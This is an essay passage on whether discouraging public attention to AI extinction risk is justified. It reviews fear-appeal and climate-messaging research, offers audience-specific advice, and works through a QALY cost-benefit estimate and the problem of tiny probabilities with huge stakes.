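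Advice can leave that freedom intact. It is fair if the adviser says what the danger is, admits that experts disagree about it, explains why this person might want to read less, and discloses any interest in the outcome. A friend who has watched someone lose sleep for a month can easily meet these conditions. The organizers of a national campaign would find it harder, because they would be addressing strangers, most of whom are not in distress, and would have to assume that those strangers can't cope.

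Concealing an extinction risk takes away people's choice about whether to learn of it. Those hiding the risk have to keep hiding it, which may mean evading questions. If the public finds out, it will have good reason to distrust later reassurances, including true ones. A doctor can explain why a patient should stop reading the news and the advice will still work, but a government could not announce that it was hiding an extinction risk to keep people calm without revealing the risk.

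Restraint by communicators can amount to concealment, but it doesn't always. A researcher who declines television interviews is not hiding anything, especially if others are speaking and the research is public. But if everyone who understood the danger agreed to keep it from voters, the effect would be the same as concealment, even if no one had lied.

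## Choosing a milder measure than avoidance

People who know about AI existential risk have many options between keeping quiet and spreading as much alarm as possible. They can give a plain warning and suggest something useful to do, talk about AI's effects on jobs or children instead, or say different things to different listeners. They can also help a badly frightened friend cut back without advising everyone else to do the same. None of these options requires hiding the risk. The choice depends partly on how people react to frightening messages, which psychologists have studied since at least 1953.

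### How fear appeals work

A fear appeal, such as an anti-smoking advert that shows a damaged lung, tries to change behaviour by stressing a danger. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes early research by Janis and Feshbach on how people protect themselves from such messages. Some stop paying attention or turn against the speaker. Others forget the message, lose interest or decide the danger is not so serious.

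A later theory, the extended parallel process model, is meant to explain when people react like this. In this model, people who hear a warning judge the threat (how bad the danger is and how likely it is to affect them) and efficacy (whether they can do anything about it and whether that would help). According to the summary in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, people who see a serious threat tend to deal with the danger if they also see a good remedy, for example by planning to get vaccinated. If they see no remedy, they tend to deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or playing the danger down.

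If the theory is right, someone who hears that AI will probably kill everyone and that nobody can stop it is likely to dismiss the idea or despair. Some people who warn about AI compare humanity to Native Americans at the time European settlers arrived. The comparison makes the threat vivid, but it implies that the outcome depends entirely on the newcomers, whereas people are still deciding how to build AI.

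*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 27,372 people in 248 groups. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, enough to take a person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The effect was 0.43 when the message also said that people could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when it said neither.

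These results support only a mild version of the theory. Fear appeals without a remedy were less persuasive but still worked on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Messages with a remedy may also have differed in other ways from those without one.

In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) combined 158 comparisons, counting only what people did or intended to do. Messages that said the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that did not mention whether it works. Telling people they were capable of the action made no clear difference.

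This is awkward for anyone warning about AI, because nobody can promise that writing to a politician will protect the writer from AI in the way a doctor can truthfully tell a patient that a vaccine protects against tetanus. The closest topic in the data was the environment, where one person's actions also do little to reduce the danger. The average effect there was only 0.06.

Nearly all of this research measures persuasion rather than suffering. In the 71 groups where researchers measured how afraid people felt, the messages raised fear by 1.00 standard deviation, more than three times the average persuasive effect across all the groups. A warning can therefore persuade people and still leave them worse off, especially if the fear lasts. Very frightening messages also don't seem to be more persuasive than moderately frightening ones, although that estimate, based on 21 comparisons, was imprecise.

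People's opinions are also easier to change than their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, in which fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

### What gloomy climate messages did in 63 countries

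Climate change is a better comparison for AI than vaccination, because no individual can prevent it. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging people to care about climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One group received "doom and gloom" messages about its consequences, while a control group read a literary passage.

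The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Finally, they let participants help the climate by doing a tedious task, searching up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

The gloomy messages increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other approach. But people who saw them planted fewer trees than the control group. The messages also reduced support for climate policies among people who doubted climate change.

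The messages may have made planting a few trees seem futile, but three other approaches also reduced tree planting, and one of them was hardly gloomy. In that one, participants wrote a letter for a child to read in the future about what they were doing for the climate. The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have had less time left for the task. Some of the reductions remained after the researchers adjusted for time, but the experiment is weaker evidence that gloom stops people from acting than it first appears.

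It is better evidence that sharing is a poor measure of a warning's success. A terrifying post about extinction could spread widely without making its readers more willing to do anything laborious, and it could harden sceptics against regulation. Personal information about a problem does not guarantee action either. In a later set of experiments, described in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, telling people the size of their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour.

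### Talking about jobs and children instead

Some campaigners want to talk less about extinction and more about harms that people can easily picture. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the fullest case for this. They suggest three psychological barriers that keep people from engaging with extinction:

- **Mortality avoidance:** people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them or clinging to what they already believe.
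- **Exponential growth bias:** people underestimate how quickly repeated doubling adds up, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself seems unrealistic.
- **Lack of personal reference:** people engage more with information that they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages and asked which would make them most likely, and which least likely, to take action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. It ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

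This ranking shows which of the 18 messages people found more persuasive, but not whether any of them would move people to act. Nobody checked whether respondents later signed or wrote anything. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and different wording might have raised the score for extinction. The focus groups cast further doubt on the winning theme, because people who cared about their jobs rarely saw them as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

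The evidence for the three barriers is weaker still. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these barriers affect how people respond to AI risk. Their claim about mortality comes from terror management theory, but Tannenbaum and colleagues tested that theory's predictions about fear appeals that mention death, and the data did not support them. Trippenbach and colleagues also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion, and they explain its success by noting that many people then remembered the Second World War. Those memories may explain why viewers could relate to the film, but they don't explain why mortality avoidance didn't prevent a film about mass death from influencing them.

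The four researchers work in advocacy, two of them at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. They believe the extinction risk is real, so they had no obvious reason to want it to rank last. But Seismic had already published research on which everyday concerns could move people to act, and the result supports a strategy based on that research. The test took place almost 11 months before Jacob Coxon's warning made extinction a major news story, so the ranking may have changed.

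Even if messages about jobs win more support, they don't inform anyone about extinction. Someone who signs a petition against layoffs may want retraining and better unemployment pay, which would do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday harms will prompt laws that also protect against catastrophe, such as compulsory testing before an AI system's release. They admit that such campaigns could achieve nothing beyond parental controls for chatbots. Some campaigners once expected people who joined over jobs to start caring about extinction later, as people who become vegan for environmental reasons often come to care about animals. At least one has since decided the strategy is a bad idea.

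Talking about job losses instead of extinction may not spare people much distress, because losing a job is easier to imagine. A campaigner who talks about jobs but mainly fears extinction could also lose the trust of supporters who find out. There is little need to choose between the subjects, since people who read headlines about AI catastrophe in online experiments stayed concerned about present harms. A speaker can raise both and say which worries them more.

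### Advice from people who warn about AI

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* also suggests starting from everyday worries, but as a way to introduce the larger subject. It advises speakers to listen first, avoid jargon and exaggeration, and admit uncertainty. Someone worried about unemployment may really fear losing control over their life, and the speaker can connect that fear to humanity losing control over AI.

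The guide warns that speakers who offer no hope "just leave people feeling hopeless". It suggests mentioning what governments and companies are already doing, and telling people that they can write to their representatives and vote on the issue. This advice fits the research on efficacy, but a speaker must not exaggerate how much these actions help. For example, a speaker can fairly mention the safety accord that AI companies signed in September 2026, but should also say that it is voluntary.

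People may also become afraid long after the conversation. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* says that most people first respond with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and often become afraid only after thinking about the subject for a long time. One campaigner grew steadily more anxious over about a year, while already donating and volunteering, and then broke down in tears one evening. Later, taking a more active part replaced much of the dread with ordinary nerves about giving presentations. This is one person's experience, and the earlier volunteering had not prevented the breakdown. But because fear can be delayed, anyone who has given a friend bad news about AI has reason to ask again a few weeks later how they are.

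Effective altruists have argued about whether bleak posts on existential risk should suggest actions readers can take. One asked others to be careful about the emotions their posts provoke, and to pair any outrage with an explanation of what they were doing and what they wanted readers to do. Another thought anger was more useful than despair because it leads people to act together, but admitted that it can also cause violence and cloud people's judgement.

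Others objected that knowing the truth matters more than morale. This is a good objection to any rule against pessimism. If people could publish bleak forecasts only alongside a remedy, readers would think the situation more hopeful than the forecasters do. Labelling bleak posts would be better, since readers who are struggling could skip them and nobody would have to pretend to be hopeful.

### What to tell different people

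The right amount of information depends on what a person can do with it and how badly it affects them. The amounts and time limits in this table are judgements, because the research on fear appeals did not test them.

| Audience | Useful exposure | Signs of harm | When to step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | An hour or two to learn the basics, then about an hour a month | Poor sleep, trouble working, withdrawing from friends, no longer enjoying things | After two weeks of any of these |
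| Adult with an anxiety disorder | One reliable source, at a set time and not before bed | Constant checking, asking for reassurance that soon wears off, panic attacks | As soon as these begin or get worse |
| Child | None needed, beyond honest answers to questions | Nightmares, stomach aches, clinginess, refusing school, asking the same question repeatedly | At once, by turning off the news; see a doctor if the signs last more than two weeks |
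| Someone facing a large, irreversible decision | Several hours of reading on both sides | Certainty about a date, haste, secrecy | When more reading no longer changes the decision, or when fear disrupts sleep |

Anyone who talks about killing themselves or attacking someone else needs urgent help from a crisis line or the emergency services, whatever they believe about AI.

A healthy adult should hear what the danger is, how widely estimates of it vary and why experts disagree. A speaker might say that some leading researchers put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% or more, while others think it extremely unlikely. The speaker could add that writing a letter asking a representative to support independent safety tests takes ten minutes and slightly increases the pressure for such tests.

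The evidence supports several parts of this advice. Fear appeals work better when they include an effective action, so the speaker should suggest one and be honest about how much it can achieve. They also work better when they ask people to do something once (an effect size of 0.43) than repeatedly (0.21), so it makes sense to ask for one letter before regular campaigning. Gruesome detail is unlikely to help. The evidence for keeping exposure short is weaker. At the Harvard book talk, relative newcomers changed their estimates most after an hour.

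An adult who has slept badly for two weeks could take a month off from AI news. Experiments in which people gave up news or social media found small benefits at best, so a month off may not be enough. If it doesn't help, the person should see a doctor, because they may need treatment or have another problem they have been blaming on AI.

**An adult with an anxiety disorder** should also hear the truth if they ask, but friends need not bring them every new estimate. At least two old studies in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection compared anxious volunteers with calmer ones. In both, the frightening message worked less well on the anxious group, moving them away from the recommended behaviour slightly in one study (an effect of −0.14) and considerably in the other (−0.68). Each anxious group had only about 50 people, and neither study concerned AI, but the results are a reason for extra care.

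The remaining advice for this group is based on judgement and ordinary clinical practice. It would be false to tell the person that there is no risk at all, and the next headline would undo the reassurance. Avoiding every mention of AI may not work either, because complete avoidance can keep the fear going. For this reason, therapists often help anxious patients face what they fear in small, planned steps. The person could stop reading about AI risk for now and agree with a therapist how and when to start again. A trusted friend could promise to tell them if anything happens that they need to act on.

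Some people resist stepping away because they think they have a duty to help prevent a catastrophe. Telling them to think of their own happiness doesn't answer this, since they have deliberately put other people first. It may help to point out that many more people now work on AI safety than a few years ago, and that someone who can't sleep is unlikely to do the work well.

**A child** can't vote or make financial plans, so knowing about the risk can do little for them. Parents don't need to raise the subject with a young child, but they should answer if the child asks, because the child may already have heard a worse version at school or in a video. A parent could ask what the child has heard, then say that some people are worried about very powerful computers, that other people disagree, and that many adults are working to make the computers safe. A parent who fears extinction shouldn't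 promise that nothing bad can happen, but a young child doesn't need to hear a probability. A teenager can follow the disagreement between experts and may want to do something, such as write a letter or start a debate at school.

Almost all of this is judgement. Tannenbaum and colleagues found only 13 groups of children, too few to tell whether fear appeals persuaded them, and parents have more important questions than whether fear persuades. Some examples that campaigners recommend for adults are unsuitable for children. For example, the Center for AI Safety suggests mentioning a teenager whom ChatGPT encouraged to commit suicide.

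**Someone about to make a large, irreversible decision**, such as leaving university, emptying a pension or getting sterilised, needs more information than most people, because their estimate of the risk could change what they do. They should write down how likely they think a catastrophe is by a particular date, and how they would feel about the decision if that date passed without one. For savings, they can compare their plan with the earlier calculation, in which a 10% risk justified saving only slightly less. They should also discuss the plan with someone who thinks the risk is low.

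People who change their plans because of AI risk should, if possible, choose a version they can reverse. A student can take a year's leave before dropping out, and a worker can reduce pension contributions before withdrawing the savings. Waiting is not always safer, especially for someone in their late thirties who wants a child. The experiment with Harold Camping's followers suggests being especially wary of certainty about a date. That small experiment and the savings calculation provide some support for this advice, but preferring reversible choices is a general rule of prudence that doesn't depend on any view about AI.

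## Adding up the costs and benefits

To weigh lost sleep against a slightly lower chance of extinction, we need a common unit. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health. They score each state of health on a scale where 0 is dead and 1 is perfect health, then multiply the score by the time a person spends in that state. NICE, which judges whether treatments are good value for England's health service, explains this method in its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026). Someone whose anxiety lowers their score from 1 to 0.9 for a year loses 0.1 QALYs.

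### A first estimate

Every input in this list is an assumption, and readers can replace any of them with their own:

- 100 million people hear about AI existential risk.
- 5% of them become distressed.
- Each distressed person loses 0.02 QALYs, or about a week of healthy life.
- The world has 8 billion people, with an average of 35 QALYs left each.

The distress causes a loss of 100 million × 0.05 × 0.02 = 100,000 QALYs. Extinction would cause a loss of 8 billion × 35 = 280 billion QALYs. Public attention is therefore worth the distress if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 100,000 / 280 billion, or about 1 in 2.8 million.

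This estimate favours curbing interest in two ways. It assumes that curbing interest would prevent all the distress, although advice to avoid the topic would probably prevent only some of it. It also assumes that none of these people would have worried about something else instead.

### Checking the health figures

A loss of 0.02 QALYs is equivalent to about eight months of mild anxiety, eight weeks of moderate anxiety or two weeks of severe anxiety. These durations follow from the standard weights used in *Grading disorder severity and averted burden by access to treatment* (Santomauro, Purcell and colleagues, 2023), by which an anxiety disorder takes away 0.030 of full health if it is mild, 0.133 if moderate and 0.523 if severe.

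*Adolescent anxiety and depression*, a study of Dutch secondary school pupils, uses a weight of 0.24 for anxiety. The average weight among Australians with anxiety disorders was 0.141. At these weights, the assumed loss of 0.02 QALYs is reasonable for a bad month or two but much too low for a bad year. If all five million distressed people were as ill as those Australians for a full year, they would lose 705,000 QALYs together.

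The legal scholar Matthew Adler proposed another way to count fear. In *Fear Assessment* (2004), he argues that regulators should predict how many "fear-days" a policy would prevent and give each a standard price, as they do for days of headache or coughing. Eight weeks of moderate anxiety for five million people is about 275 million fear-days. At $100,000 per QALY, each fear-day would cost about $36, which seems a plausible price for avoiding a day of moderate anxiety. Adler also thinks regulators should treat fear as only one cost among many.

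The figure of 35 QALYs is based on remaining life expectancy and average health. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) estimates that the average living person has about 40 years left. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) found an average health score of 0.891 among English adults, and 40 × 0.891 is about 36. Health is worse in many countries, but an average of 25 QALYs would only move the break-even point to 1 in 2 million.

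### Adding spoiled plans, deaths and delay

Fear can also disrupt people's plans. Suppose 1% of those who hear the warnings make a mistake that costs them $10,000, such as leaving a course they should have finished. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, calculate that an old American threshold of $50,000 per QALY would now be more than $100,000 if it had kept up with inflation and incomes. At $100,000 per QALY, a million such mistakes are equivalent to losing another 100,000 QALYs.

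Suppose rash reactions to AI warnings cause as many deaths as the roughly 1,600 extra deaths that may have occurred on American roads after September 2001. At 35 QALYs per death, that is 56,000 QALYs lost. Ten killings a year for ten years would add 3,500. These guesses are deliberately high, since the only attack described so far injured nobody.

Delaying useful AI could do far more harm. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one in ten deaths, as assumed in the earlier calculation, and each person saved gained ten more QALYs, a single day of delay would lose 170,000 QALYs, which is more than all the distress in the first estimate.

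| Change to the first estimate | Total cost in QALYs | Attention must lower the risk by at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| Add spoiled plans, accidents and killings | 260,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Each distressed person loses 0.141 QALYs | 705,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| As above, and 25% of hearers are distressed | 3.5 million | 1 in 79,000 |
| Count only the lives of 330 million Americans | 100,000 | 1 in 116,000 |
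| Add a one-year delay to useful AI | 62 million | 1 in 4,500 |

Only delay changes the result by a factor of hundreds, but it is also one of the main ways attention could make AI safer. If the risk is 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes at least about 1/450 of that risk. This threshold is lower than the one calculated earlier in lives, because many of the people who die each year are old and would gain fewer years.

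Bostrom assumes much larger benefits from AI. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it at once would give living people longer lives on average than never building it, unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded 97%. When he accounts for safety research during a delay, he often finds that waiting a few years is better, but he seldom favours waiting much longer. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, criticises Bostrom for focusing only on people alive today. Counting future generations would make extinction much worse and so justify longer delays.

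### How small the risk would have to be

The break-even point means little without an estimate of the total risk, since attention can't remove more risk than there is.

| Total risk of extinction from AI | Share of it that attention must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 part in 280,000 |
| 1% | 1 part in 28,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 part in 280 |
| 1 in a million | 36% |
| 1 in a billion | Impossible |

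If the total risk is one in a billion, removing all of it saves 280 QALYs on average. The distress takes away 100,000 QALYs, so curbing interest is clearly better. The same is true of any risk below 1 in 2.8 million.

Few published estimates are anywhere near that low. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. A forum post, *red teaming existential risk from ai*, argues that experts consistently overestimate the dangers in their own field, that forecasts more than ten years ahead are nearly useless, and that the base rate of human extinction is zero.

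These are good reasons to distrust a figure of 10%, but they don't support one in a billion. Humanity has never built a superintelligence, so its survival so far is little evidence of what would happen if it did. And if nobody can forecast the risk accurately, nobody can be almost certain that it is negligible. Someone who thinks there is a 99% chance of no danger and a 1% chance that the risk is 10% should put the overall risk at 0.1%. Attention would then have to reduce that risk by only one part in 2,800.

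### When attention might raise the risk

Public attention could bring about independent safety checks, or it could persuade governments to race harder. Suppose it changes the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is worth 2.8 million QALYs, but nobody knows in which direction. If p is the probability that it helps, attention is worthwhile when:

p × 2.8 million − (1 − p) × 2.8 million > 100,000

Public attention does more good than harm on average, even counting the distress it causes, if the probability p that it helps is above about 51.8%. If p is below 50%, attention does harm on average even if it distresses nobody. The distress therefore changes the conclusion only for someone who puts p between 50% and 51.8%. Counting spoiled plans, accidents and killings as well raises the upper limit to 54.6%.

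Distress matters more if the effect is smaller. With an effect of 1 in a million, attention needs a 68% chance of helping, and with an effect of 1 in 2.8 million, it has to be certain to help. The required chance also rises if backfiring would raise the risk by more than helping would lower it. If attention would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000 when it helps but raise it by twice as much when it backfires, it again needs a 68% chance of helping.

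For anyone who thinks the effect could be as large as 1 in 100,000, finding out whether public attention helps or backfires is much more useful than getting a more accurate count of readers who lose sleep.

### What one person gains by looking away

If attention lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, and all 100 million people who hear about it contribute equally, each contributes 0.028 QALYs, or about ten days of healthy life. Nearly all of this goes to other people, and each person gets back only about a ten-thousandth of a second of their own contribution. The expected loss to their own health is 5% × 0.02 = 0.001 QALYs, or about nine hours. A person who cares only about their own health would therefore do better to look away, but if everyone does, humanity loses 2.8 million QALYs to save 100,000.

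The hearers might still be better off without the warning. A fall in risk of 1 in 100,000 gives each of them about three more hours of life on average, but they lose nine. Almost 99% of the benefit goes to the 7.9 billion people who never heard the warning. Attention has to lower the risk by at least 1 in 35,000 for the hearers as a group to benefit. Above that level, a hearer still gains by being the only one to look away, but hearers lose on average if they all do.

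The averages also don't show the effect on the people who suffer most. At 1 in 100,000, a distressed person loses 0.02 QALYs and contributes 0.028 if they do as much as everyone else. If distress reduces their contribution to less than about 70% of that, the world is better off when they stop following the subject, provided this ends their distress. The same calculation gives no reason for the other 95 million to stop.

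### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

Even a tiny probability, multiplied by a large enough disaster, can seem to justify almost anything. In 2008, opponents of a new particle accelerator near Geneva feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) values each life at $5 million and multiplies by the world's population, with results that look "extremely unfavorable for particle-accelerator projects". With 6.8 billion people, the loss would be $34 quadrillion, so even a one-in-ten-million chance of it would be an expected loss of $3.4 billion.

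Philosophers call the general problem fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it as the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. Someone who accepts this view could demand great sacrifices from people today to prevent a disaster that will almost certainly never happen.

It is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. Suppose a person is sure to receive a prize and can swap it for one 1,000 times as good, at the price of cutting the chance of getting it by 1%. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 1,000 swaps, the person has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of an unimaginably large prize, and will probably get nothing. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value such gambles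 has one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, and recommends giving up any sure thing for a tiny enough chance of something enormous.
- It is timid, and at some point allows a person to refuse a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It is non-transitive, so each swap can be an improvement even though the last gamble is no better than the original prize.

People don't want to be reckless or timid in ordinary life either. In Francis's *Summary* of the paper, a timid person runs out of toilet paper rather than risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops, and a reckless person borrows from a loan shark to pay for a party because they might win the lottery.

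One way to avoid recklessness is to treat very small probabilities as zero. A *Summary* of work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen describes this as protection against "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed stranger talks someone out of their wallet by promising an astronomical reward. The rule needs a cut-off, and its result depends on what people apply it to. With a cut-off of one in a million, a 10% risk of extinction would still count, but any one reader's effect on that risk would not. Drivers using the same cut-off would ignore the benefit of a seat belt on one short trip, since the chance that it saves a life is below one in a million, even though the belt is clearly worthwhile over thousands of trips. Readers' small effects also have to be added together before anyone can decide whether they are negligible.

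The objection is strongest against arguments that count all the people who might ever live. Shulman and Thornley say that such arguments "overshoot", because they would justify extreme sacrifices by people today for a minuscule reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley count only people alive today and use the methods that governments already apply to road safety. On cautious assumptions, they find that if the United States spent $400 billion on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and this lowered the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade, the benefits would be worth $646 billion. The first estimate here also counts only living people, so the stakes it implies are very large but limited.

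Governments have made large sacrifices to avoid smaller risks than the one many AI researchers describe. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Physicists had a strong reason to dismiss the fear that a particle accelerator would create a dangerous black hole, since cosmic rays with more energy than the accelerator produces have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, but nobody has comparable evidence that superintelligence is safe.

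These replies don't fully resolve the problems with the calculation. Someone convinced that public attention raises the risk by one in a million could use the same arithmetic to justify suppression, since that increase would mean an expected loss of 280,000 QALYs. When the stakes are this large, anyone can get the answer they want by assuming a tiny effect in the right direction. An effect should therefore count only if there is some evidence for its direction.

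### An effect nobody has measured

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is a guess. Nobody has measured how much public attention changes the risk, and probably nobody can, because that would require comparing our world with one in which the public had never heard the warnings.

Breaking the estimate into steps at least makes it easier to criticise. Suppose the risk is 10%, there is a 1% chance that public attention produces a safety law that would not otherwise have passed, and the law removes 1% of the risk. Multiplying these gives an expected reduction in risk of 1 in 100,000. If the risk is only 1%, the reduction is one in a million, which is just enough to offset the distress, spoiled plans, accidents and killings. But a 1% chance that attention leads to a race that adds 1% to the risk would exactly cancel the benefit. The first two such effects to appear in 2026 were an accord on outside audits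 and a task force for staying ahead in AI, so both possibilities deserve some weight.

Published models of spending on AI safety don't settle whether public interest does more good than harm. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that even on the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, it would be worth giving up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger. That figure is for guaranteed protection, which public attention doesn't offer. Jones's results also depend on how well the spending works.

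Nobody has measured the effect of attention, so people who want to curb interest in AI risk also have to assume a value for it, and zero is as much a guess as 1 in 100,000.

### Who bears the harm

Adding QALYs treats a week of dread for one person as equal to a few minutes each for thousands of others. Cheng and colleagues note that some critics doubt whether the surveys behind QALYs justify comparing and adding up different people's health. Even people who accept the method may think those who suffer most should count for more.

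NICE already makes an adjustment of this kind. When a condition takes away a large part of a patient's future health, NICE multiplies the QALYs gained from treatment by 1.2 or 1.7. Multiplying the harm from distress by 1.7 would move the break-even point from 1 in 2.8 million to 1 in 1.6 million. But people killed by extinction would lose all their remaining years, so they have an even stronger claim to the extra weight. Applying it to them too would return the break-even point to 1 in 2.8 million.

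A more basic objection is that no number of very small benefits can justify serious harm to one person. If public attention lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, people gain an average of three hours of life, while each distressed person loses a week. But attention will probably make no difference to whether people survive, and if it does prevent extinction, each survivor gains decades rather than hours. Philosophers disagree about whether to compare people's prospects beforehand or what finally happens to them, and whether the objection succeeds depends on which comparison is right.

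Treatment can also reduce the harm to people distressed by AI. Santomauro and colleagues estimate that giving everyone with an anxiety disorder the best available treatment would lower the average disability weight from 0.141 to 0.056. If treatment worked as well for people distressed by AI, it would remove about 60% of the harm from their distress, and no one else would have to stop paying attention to the risk.
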